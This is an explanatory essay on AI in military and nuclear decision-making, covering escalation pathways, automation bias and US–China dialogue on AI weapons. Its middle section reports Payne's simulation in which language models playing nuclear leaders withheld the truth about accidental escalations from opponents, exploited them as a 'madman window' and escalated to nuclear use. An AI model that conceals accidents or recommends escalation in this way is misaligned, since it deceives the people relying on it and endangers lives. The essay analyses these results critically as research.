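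In an invented example of 1,000 incidents of this kind, the weapon malfunctioned in 100 and somebody ordered the attack in the other 900. The state responsible always says "accident" after a malfunction, and also says it after 90 per cent of the ordered attacks, because lying has few consequences. The victims therefore hear 910 such claims, of which 100 are true. Hearing the claim raises the probability of an accident from 10 to about 11 per cent.

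Suppose the state can also show a test record, made before the incident, that documents this kind of failure. It could produce one after 80 per cent of accidents but only 10 per cent of attacks. Out of 1,000 incidents, that gives 80 records from accidents and 90 from attacks, so the record alone raises the probability of an accident from 10 per cent to about 47 per cent. The size of the increase depends on how much more often the evidence appears after an accident than after an attack. That ratio is 1 to 0.9 for the bare claim and 8 to 1 for the record.

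At a 47 per cent probability of an accident, an attack is still slightly more likely, but a leader would have a reason to wait for more information before retaliating. The increase in that probability depends on the record being hard to fake. If attackers could produce a convincing fake half the time, the probability of an accident would be only about 15 per cent. The result also depends on the victim's initial suspicion. A government that thought only 1 per cent of such incidents were accidents would raise its estimate to about 7 per cent. Testing therefore has a diplomatic use as well as a technical one, though militaries dislike showing rivals how their weapons fail.

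### Accidents in a simulated crisis

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, built accidents into a simulated nuclear crisis. He had three LLMs (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The 30 possible actions ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. When a model chose a nuclear action, from threats upward, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with a more extreme one. Only that model was told that the change was an accident, though it could tell its opponent.

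Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, and no model told its opponent that an accidental escalation was unintended. Opponents read the accidents as deliberate aggression. Some models looked for an advantage in their own accidents. GPT-5.2 wrote that one had opened "a 'madman' window" in which the other side might believe it would escalate unpredictably. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose an extreme but lesser action, and an accident escalated it to all-out war.

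At least one side used nuclear weapons in 20 of the games. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with a deadline.

These results are alarming, but the game's design encouraged escalation. The side that chose the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. In one scenario, both leaders were told that whoever hesitated faced annihilation. The briefings described one of the two leaders as erratic, which gave the opponent a ready explanation for any surprise. And because chance altered so few moves, players who assumed a move was intentional were usually right, as were the victims in the arithmetic above.

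No people played the same games, so the results cannot show that human leaders would have been more careful or more honest. Twenty-one games are also too few to estimate rates precisely, and newer models have replaced all three. Still, the simulation gives a reason not to assume that an AI adviser will recommend admitting to an accident. This matters because an early, credible admission may be the best chance of stopping the crisis.

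### From the launch order to the information behind it

In 2019 Shanahan addressed the nuclear danger by keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, which he called "the ultimate human decision". The JAIC took no part in modernising it, according to Breaking Defense. Two American analysts had recently argued that the United States needed its own version of "Dead Hand", a Soviet Cold War system. Shanahan had read their proposal and answered, "No. We do not." According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), the Soviet system, once switched on, monitored for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected them and found no working link to the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a bunker.

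Shanahan still holds that view. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed the principle that AI should not launch nuclear weapons. But in his September 2025 article for *Arms Control Today*, Shanahan treats a ban on such launches as the easier part of the problem. He writes that AI used elsewhere could still give leaders "false confidence in the information" they use to make decisions.

Shanahan separates two terms that people often confuse. Nuclear command and control (NC2) is the exercise of the president's authority over nuclear weapons, which includes managing the forces, planning, monitoring events, making the decision and carrying it out. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) includes the equipment, facilities, procedures and people used to do this. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems. Many more ordinary military systems feed information into them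 or could do so, and Shanahan counts Project Maven's computer vision models among the possible influences.

Shanahan's position has changed considerably. In 2019 he was planning to move the JAIC into intelligence analysis and targeting, and he spoke as if keeping AI out of the nuclear system would be enough. He now wants studies of how AI in those same fields could affect a nuclear decision.

The boundary may already be less secure than Shanahan suggests. He wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal NC2 procedures. But participants in a February 2025 workshop said AI was already in parts of the American system, mainly early warning and signals processing, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025). Much of this AI is older, rule-based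 software, which may explain the disagreement. His article also quotes the head of US Strategic Command, who told senators in March 2025 that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making" under human authority.

### How AI could mislead a nuclear decision

Shanahan describes four pathways to escalation. In the first, errors spread from one system to another. One model might mislabel a vehicle in a satellite image, a second might combine that label with radar data, and a third might write the summary that reaches a commander. By then the mistake appears to have several sources behind it. Models that work together may also behave in ways that nobody programmed, which Shanahan calls emergent behaviour.

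Stanford researcher Herbert Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, uses a 1979 false alarm to illustrate how a machine could be confidently wrong. That November, somebody loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer, which then reported an attack. Lin argues that an AI combining the sensor data would almost certainly have judged the attack real, because a realistic tape contains all the data that a real attack would produce. Only someone who could look beyond the sensors would have found the mistake.

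A person in that position may not check, because automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, is a particular danger in a crisis. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a computer's warning of an American strike was false and did not report it. Schwartz and Horowitz worry that another officer in his position might trust the machine. They also describe VRYAN, a Soviet program for estimating the risk of an American first strike. Its operators fed it data selected to fit their belief that the United States was aggressive, and its biased output contributed to a nuclear scare later in 1983. VRYAN is a good historical precedent for Shanahan's argument because it contributed to the scare even though it could not launch anything.

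Automation bias also weakens the promise to keep a human in charge. Lin imagines a fully automated chain that runs from the satellites to a recommendation for the leader. A human makes the decision, but only with information the machine supplied. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop added that people who rely on machines for years may lose the skill to do without them. Shanahan is "equally wary" of people who dismiss a machine's warning in favour of a gut feeling.

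The next pathway to escalation is the use of AI in conventional forces. Leaders may not know that AI has shaped their view of events, so they have no reason to question that view. A conventional system's actions could also start a nuclear crisis. In another of Lin's scenarios, an AI has permission to attack satellites that guide conventional weapons. If those satellites also serve the enemy's nuclear forces, the enemy could take the attack as preparation for a nuclear strike.

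Shanahan considers LLMs a more immediate risk than people assume. An analyst might use one to summarise reports on a topic unrelated to nuclear weapons, and the summary could later end up in a nuclear assessment without being labelled as AI-generated. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. He also points out that there are very few real cases to train a model on, since nuclear weapons have been used in war only twice and there have been only a few serious crises.

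*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on this pathway. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers varied the country and some of the wording to produce 9,514 prompts. Eight American and Chinese models answered each prompt five times, always choosing from a fixed list. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers. They recommended threats much more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers depending on the model.

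The models' inconsistency is more worrying. They gave the same answer all five times on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent they recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who asked only once would get a reasoned answer and no sign that asking again might produce a different one. The models also chose nuclear threats or use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10 per cent when advising the United States. This difference need not be bias, since countries have different nuclear doctrines.

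Nuclear use was rare here but almost universal in Payne's games, partly because a game lasted about 16 turns on average, which gave each side many chances to escalate, whereas Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's models also faced an opponent and a scoring system that rewarded force. But a multiple-choice question is no closer than those games to a real crisis, in which a leader can ask for more information, consult allies or send a private message. Jensen and colleagues also did not put their questions to human experts, so their study doesn't show whether officers would have been more consistent. Both studies are better evidence of what a model might contribute to a staff paper than of what a president would do with that paper.

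AI agents, the last of the four pathways, can act across networks without waiting for instructions. Shanahan thinks it will be much harder to enforce limits on what an agent does than to direct it to a task. Hacking adds to the danger. Schwartz and Horowitz cite wargames with officers and officials in which many players who could hack the opponent's NC3 did so during a tense crisis. If an agent behaved strangely at such a moment, its behavior could look like the result of an enemy attack, whatever the cause.

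### Finding the hidden missiles

AI could also make a nuclear strike more likely even when it works as intended. Nuclear powers hide some of their missiles in submarines and on mobile launchers so that no surprise attack can destroy them all. A country that is sure it can retaliate has little reason to fire first. If a rival could use AI to find those submarines and launchers reliably, it might be tempted to destroy them in a crisis. The country that owns them, fearing such an attack, might be tempted to fire its missiles before it lost them.

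A rival would have to find every submarine, because any it missed could still destroy cities. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a country had ten submarines at sea and its rival had a 90 per cent chance of locating each one independently. The rival would find all ten only about a third of the time. Lin notes that the submarines are very small and the oceans very large, and neither he nor Shanahan claims that anyone can track them reliably today. But leaders act on what they believe about a rival's technology, so inflated claims about AI tracking could add to the risk of escalation before the technology exists.

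Lin also points out that the danger depends on the weapons as well as the AI. Missiles in fixed silos are easy to find even without AI, so their owner may plan to launch them on warning, before an attack arrives. This makes a false alarm much more dangerous. A country that gave up its silo missiles would reduce that risk whatever software it used.

### The case for using AI anyway

Shanahan grants that AI could make nuclear war less likely by improving early warning, helping to verify arms control agreements and making warheads safer. He thinks the risks outweigh these benefits where AI greatly speeds up decisions or reduces the human role in a launch. He also lists more consistent tracking of an adversary's forces as a benefit, but it is hard to separate from the tracking he fears.

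Lin prefers to judge each use of AI separately. A use is less risky if mistakes cause little harm, people have time to review the output, there is a clear right answer to check it against, and the rest of the system can carry on without it. Predicting which missile parts will fail meets most of these conditions, while recommending a course of action in a crisis meets few. This approach is more practical than a general warning. Shanahan would probably accept most of it but object that several uses could each meet the conditions and still mislead a leader in combination.

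Supporters of AI in nuclear command often say it would give leaders more time to decide. Some participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop agreed, but others worried that faster analysis would encourage faster decisions and leave less time. The workshop report recommends first checking whether a change in doctrine or a simpler upgrade would achieve the same thing with less risk.

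Schwartz and Horowitz studied whether automation might make nuclear threats more effective. They asked members of the British public and 117 members of Parliament to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened a nuclear strike if NATO used missiles or aircraft against Russian forces. In one version, Vladimir Putin kept control of the decision to launch, and in another, a computer would launch automatically.

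In the first public survey, of 800 people, respondents put the chance that Russia would carry out the threat about 12 percentage points higher when it was automated. Respondents to a second survey, with milder wording, also found the automated threat more credible, but it was not clearly better at making them back down. The politicians thought the two threats about equally credible, at 39 per cent each, yet they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that when a computer was in charge, the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates or may have thought backing down was easier to justify.

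Schwartz and Horowitz told every survey respondent that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was switched on, which would be hard to establish in a real crisis. They do not recommend building such a system. But their results cast some doubt on Shanahan's view that automated launch is relatively easy to prohibit, because a government that wanted to frighten its rivals might see a use for it. It could even pretend to have such a system. Participants in the workshop feared that in a crisis a state might assume, without being told, that its adversary had automated its launches.

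## What talks between the United States and China can achieve

A government that wants a rival to believe its account of an accident has to build credibility long before the accident happens. Shanahan thinks talks with China are the way to do this, though in 2019, when he was running the JAIC, he was wary of negotiations like those that limited nuclear weapons in the Cold War. He said he did not use the term "arms control" for AI, which was "largely a commercial technology", according to Breaking Defense. He preferred "international rules and norms and behavior", at least as a starting point. Norms would have restricted the United States less than a treaty, because a state can break a norm without breaking the law. Shanahan also said openly at the time that the United States would put AI into weapons.

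Commercial use alone does not rule out arms control. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which both countries have joined, bans the use of chlorine as a weapon but lets industry make it. AI is harder to control mainly because it is harder to inspect. An inspector can visit a chemical plant, but a software update that outsiders cannot see could let a piloted drone choose its own targets.

Shanahan has since softened. In his 2025 article on nuclear command, he still thought a formal agreement on AI and nuclear launches unlikely in the near term, but he was content for governments to discuss it in "arms control dialogues". He also accepted that closer study might justify "outright prohibitions" on some uses of AI in nuclear operations. Marcus reports that he even found the proposals for global guardrails in Yudkowsky and Soares's book worth "serious consideration", though he doubted their prediction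 of extinction.

### Learning what the other side means

Shanahan joined the Track 2 talks around 2020, soon after he retired. Unlike Track 1 talks, which are between governments, Track 2 talks bring together experts and former officials, who can speak more freely because they don't commit their governments to anything. The Americans and Chinese were then working on shared definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for the military use of autonomous weapons. Shanahan told DefenseScoop that it took a while to discover that the two sides defined a lethal autonomous weapon system differently and "were talking past each other". They understood the difference only after both had put their definitions in writing. Even simple words caused confusion, since the Chinese might use a word that translates as "platform" where the Americans said "system".

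China and the United States officially define lethal autonomous weapons differently. In a position paper for United Nations talks in 2018, China limited the term to weapons with five features, including that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started and that it could learn to act in ways that went beyond human expectations. The Pentagon's definition also covers weapons that an operator can still stop. A drone with an off switch could therefore count as autonomous under the American definition but not the Chinese one. China could sincerely promise never to field lethal autonomous weapons and still build many weapons that Americans would consider lethal and autonomous.

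The group moved on from definitions to testing. In May 2024 it met in Thailand, where the American participants hoped to finalise a set of proposed standards. They had discussed their plans with Pentagon officials and intended to report back afterwards. The next theme was to be generative AI and chemical and biological weapons.

Testing suits this kind of cooperation because neither side has to reveal its results. Experts could agree, for example, that a drone should be tested against jammed communications and false sensor readings before it enters service, and each military could run the tests in private. Each country gains if the other's weapons do only what their commanders intend. But neither can confirm that the other ran the tests, and a more dependable Chinese weapon would also be more dangerous to Americans in a war.

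### Investigating an accident without inspectors

The former senior American official who described the exercise about the dead pilot also told DefenseScoop about a proposed standard for investigating accidents, such as a death or the loss of a major asset like a tank or a ship. The official thought this was one of the more practical parts of the guidelines. China and the United States would probably not let each other's investigators examine their wreckage, but each would want to know that the other would find the cause and keep the weapon out of service until it had fixed the fault.

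A workable standard would have to make a country's investigation of itself believable to outsiders. The two militaries could agree in advance which incidents to report and how quickly, so that failing to report one on time would count as a breach. They would also need records that nobody could rewrite afterwards. For example, on the day a military finishes a test report, it could give its rival a digital fingerprint of the report, a short code computed from the file. The code reveals nothing about the contents. If the military later discloses the report, the rival can recompute the code to check that the file is unchanged. A match would not prove that the original report was honest.

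Withdrawing a weapon is also partly visible. Satellites can often show whether a class of ship or aircraft has stopped operating, but not whether engineers have corrected the software. A country that lied about having ordered an attack would lose the use of those ships or aircraft if it withdrew them to support the lie.

All of this is slow, as the Senate's long wait for the Minab report showed. A government that takes so long to inform its own legislature is unlikely to satisfy Beijing within hours. Even with an investigation standard, the most it could offer on the first night of a crisis is a promise of evidence by a known date. The standard would do more to persuade a rival later that the accident will not happen again.

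### What the governments have agreed

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, while Shanahan's group was meeting in Thailand. Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at the Brookings Institution, called the official meeting "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). He said the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda and what they would achieve. The Biden administration did not try again.

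Talks between the two countries' leaders had more success. When Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they endorsed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan welcomed this but called it an opening move, since the statement binds neither country. He also pointed out that such language is easily dropped. The State Department's draft of a voluntary declaration on military AI asked governments to keep humans in control of every action critical to nuclear decisions, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons.

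Official talks resumed only in 2026. According to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026), Trump and Xi agreed to them in Beijing in May. The two sides held a first session in September as part of their trade consultations, China's commerce ministry said (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, they announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The White House said the two leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), but the Chinese announcement called it AI.

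Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the broadest claim about military AI after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. He said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If Beijing sees it the same way, the two countries have extended the Lima principle from nuclear weapons to any large use of force. But the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has Xi calling for AI to remain under human control and doesn't mention military decisions. Official summaries leave things out, so the omission doesn't prove that Bessent was wrong, but Washington would have little evidence to cite if China later disagreed about what Xi had accepted.

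Even Bessent's version would change little. Nobody has defined a "major" operation. The American campaign against Iran would have complied because people decided to launch it, no matter how quickly their staff approved individual strikes. The agreement would not cover a malfunction that killed a single pilot, because nobody would have launched an operation.

The incident channel may prove more useful. Bessent wants either side to be able to send a prompt warning about a serious incident involving its models. But as of 17 November, before the next round of the dialogue, neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). After a weapons accident, a warning would have to reach military commanders within hours, and it is not clear that a channel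 that came out of trade talks could do that.

Shanahan asked in 2023 for talks that included defence representatives with hands-on experience of AI. Hass and his Brookings colleague R. David Edelman expected the new official talks to concentrate instead on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and thought they might also cover terrorists' use of AI to make biological weapons. Both governments can regard criminals and terrorists as threats, so these subjects are easier to discuss than military accidents, in which each government would see the other as the threat.

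Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. In Shenzhen, they and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks (Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)).

### Objections from hawks and from treaty campaigners

Some critics say the unofficial talks help Chinese intelligence. The former official told DefenseScoop that every meeting probably includes somebody there to collect information on the Americans, but was untroubled: "We actually want to impart information." A report sent through Chinese intelligence might reach Beijing's leaders faster. Shanahan said he "understands completely" why people are pessimistic about the talks, and that he goes into every meeting with his "eyes wide open".

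These replies work for information that the United States wants China to have, such as how it defines an autonomous weapon or why it tests for a certain fault. They are weaker for details of how a particular weapon fails, which an enemy could exploit. Former officials told Chow that talks on AI safety also give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. The United States may have more to learn from an exchange than China does, because the Pentagon publishes its weapons policy and Congress's auditors publish its failings, whereas Shanahan once called the Chinese side a black hole. That advantage shrinks if the Chinese participants know little about the PLA's work or are not allowed to discuss it.

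Another complaint is that unofficial texts bind nobody. Edelman, who has taken part in a long-running Track 2 dialogue, considers this an advantage, because governments can let outsiders explore an idea and still deny any part in it. They can then adopt some of the result or none of it. This fairly describes how a proposal begins, but a government eventually has to adopt it.

The two sides may also want different things from testing. The former official recalled that, in a discussion of acceptable error rates, a Chinese official proposed "a 75% safety level". When the Americans asked whether a 25 per cent risk of an accident was acceptable, he replied, "what's the cost of that? One dead American?" The former official thought he might have been joking, and one anonymous recollection is weak evidence of Chinese policy. But it illustrates a real problem in that the country deciding how much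 risk to accept may not be the one whose people would die.

The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing whether it applies to each mission or to the weapon's whole service life. A 25 per cent chance of an accident on each mission would mean about a 94 per cent chance of at least one accident in ten missions. A weapon with a 25 per cent chance of an accident over its whole service life would be far safer. Experts could agree on how to measure the risk even if their governments never agreed on how much to accept, and each side would then at least know how much risk it faced.

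Campaigners for a binding treaty criticise Shanahan's approach for the opposite reason. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wants a global ban on autonomous weapons, and from that point of view norms are too weak because a government can abandon them when it is most tempted to. The Pentagon's readiness to waive its own testing rules supports this criticism, since a voluntary code would be even easier to ignore. Years of talks about norms can also give governments an excuse not to negotiate anything stronger.

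But a treaty would have to include the United States and China to restrain their rivalry, and neither looks ready to sign a strong one. Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposed global rules that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A ban that used China's 2018 definition would cover almost nothing that either military is likely to build. Treaty negotiators would therefore need the work on definitions and testing that Shanahan's group has been doing, which is a good reason to do it whichever side is right about norms.

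### Whether Track 2 has changed anything

The best evidence is that the talks influence what leaders discuss. A participant in the Thailand meeting told DefenseScoop that AI probably would not have been among the seven results of the Biden–Xi summit in November 2023 "had it not been for Track 2 dialogues". Officials needed time to get comfortable with such a complicated subject before recommending it to their leaders, and former officials like Shanahan could brief old colleagues over a beer. This account is plausible, and the participant was in a position to know, but also had an interest in crediting the talks. ChatGPT had come out a year before the summit, and the two presidents might well have discussed AI anyway.

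Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019, and had held 11 rounds by January 2025. It is not known whether these are the meetings Shanahan attends. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief who led the American side, said in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025) that the participants had found they agreed on human control of nuclear launches before Biden and Xi endorsed it in the Lima statement. The United States had already taken this position in a 2022 paper with Britain and France, so any change was on the Chinese side. The order of events fits Kahl's suggestion that the dialogue helped, but Chinese leaders may have had their own reasons.

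The same dialogue published a glossary of AI terms in August 2024, a modest but real result. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua thought the dialogue had achieved its original aim of building understanding among the experts, but admitted that tension between the two countries had limited its progress.

There is no public evidence that Track 2 work has changed how either military tests or uses its weapons. Some effects would be hard to see, because a government that adopts an idea from deniable talks has no reason to credit them. A shared rule for reporting accidents would be easier to detect, since it could reassure a rival only if the rival knew about it, but neither government has announced one.
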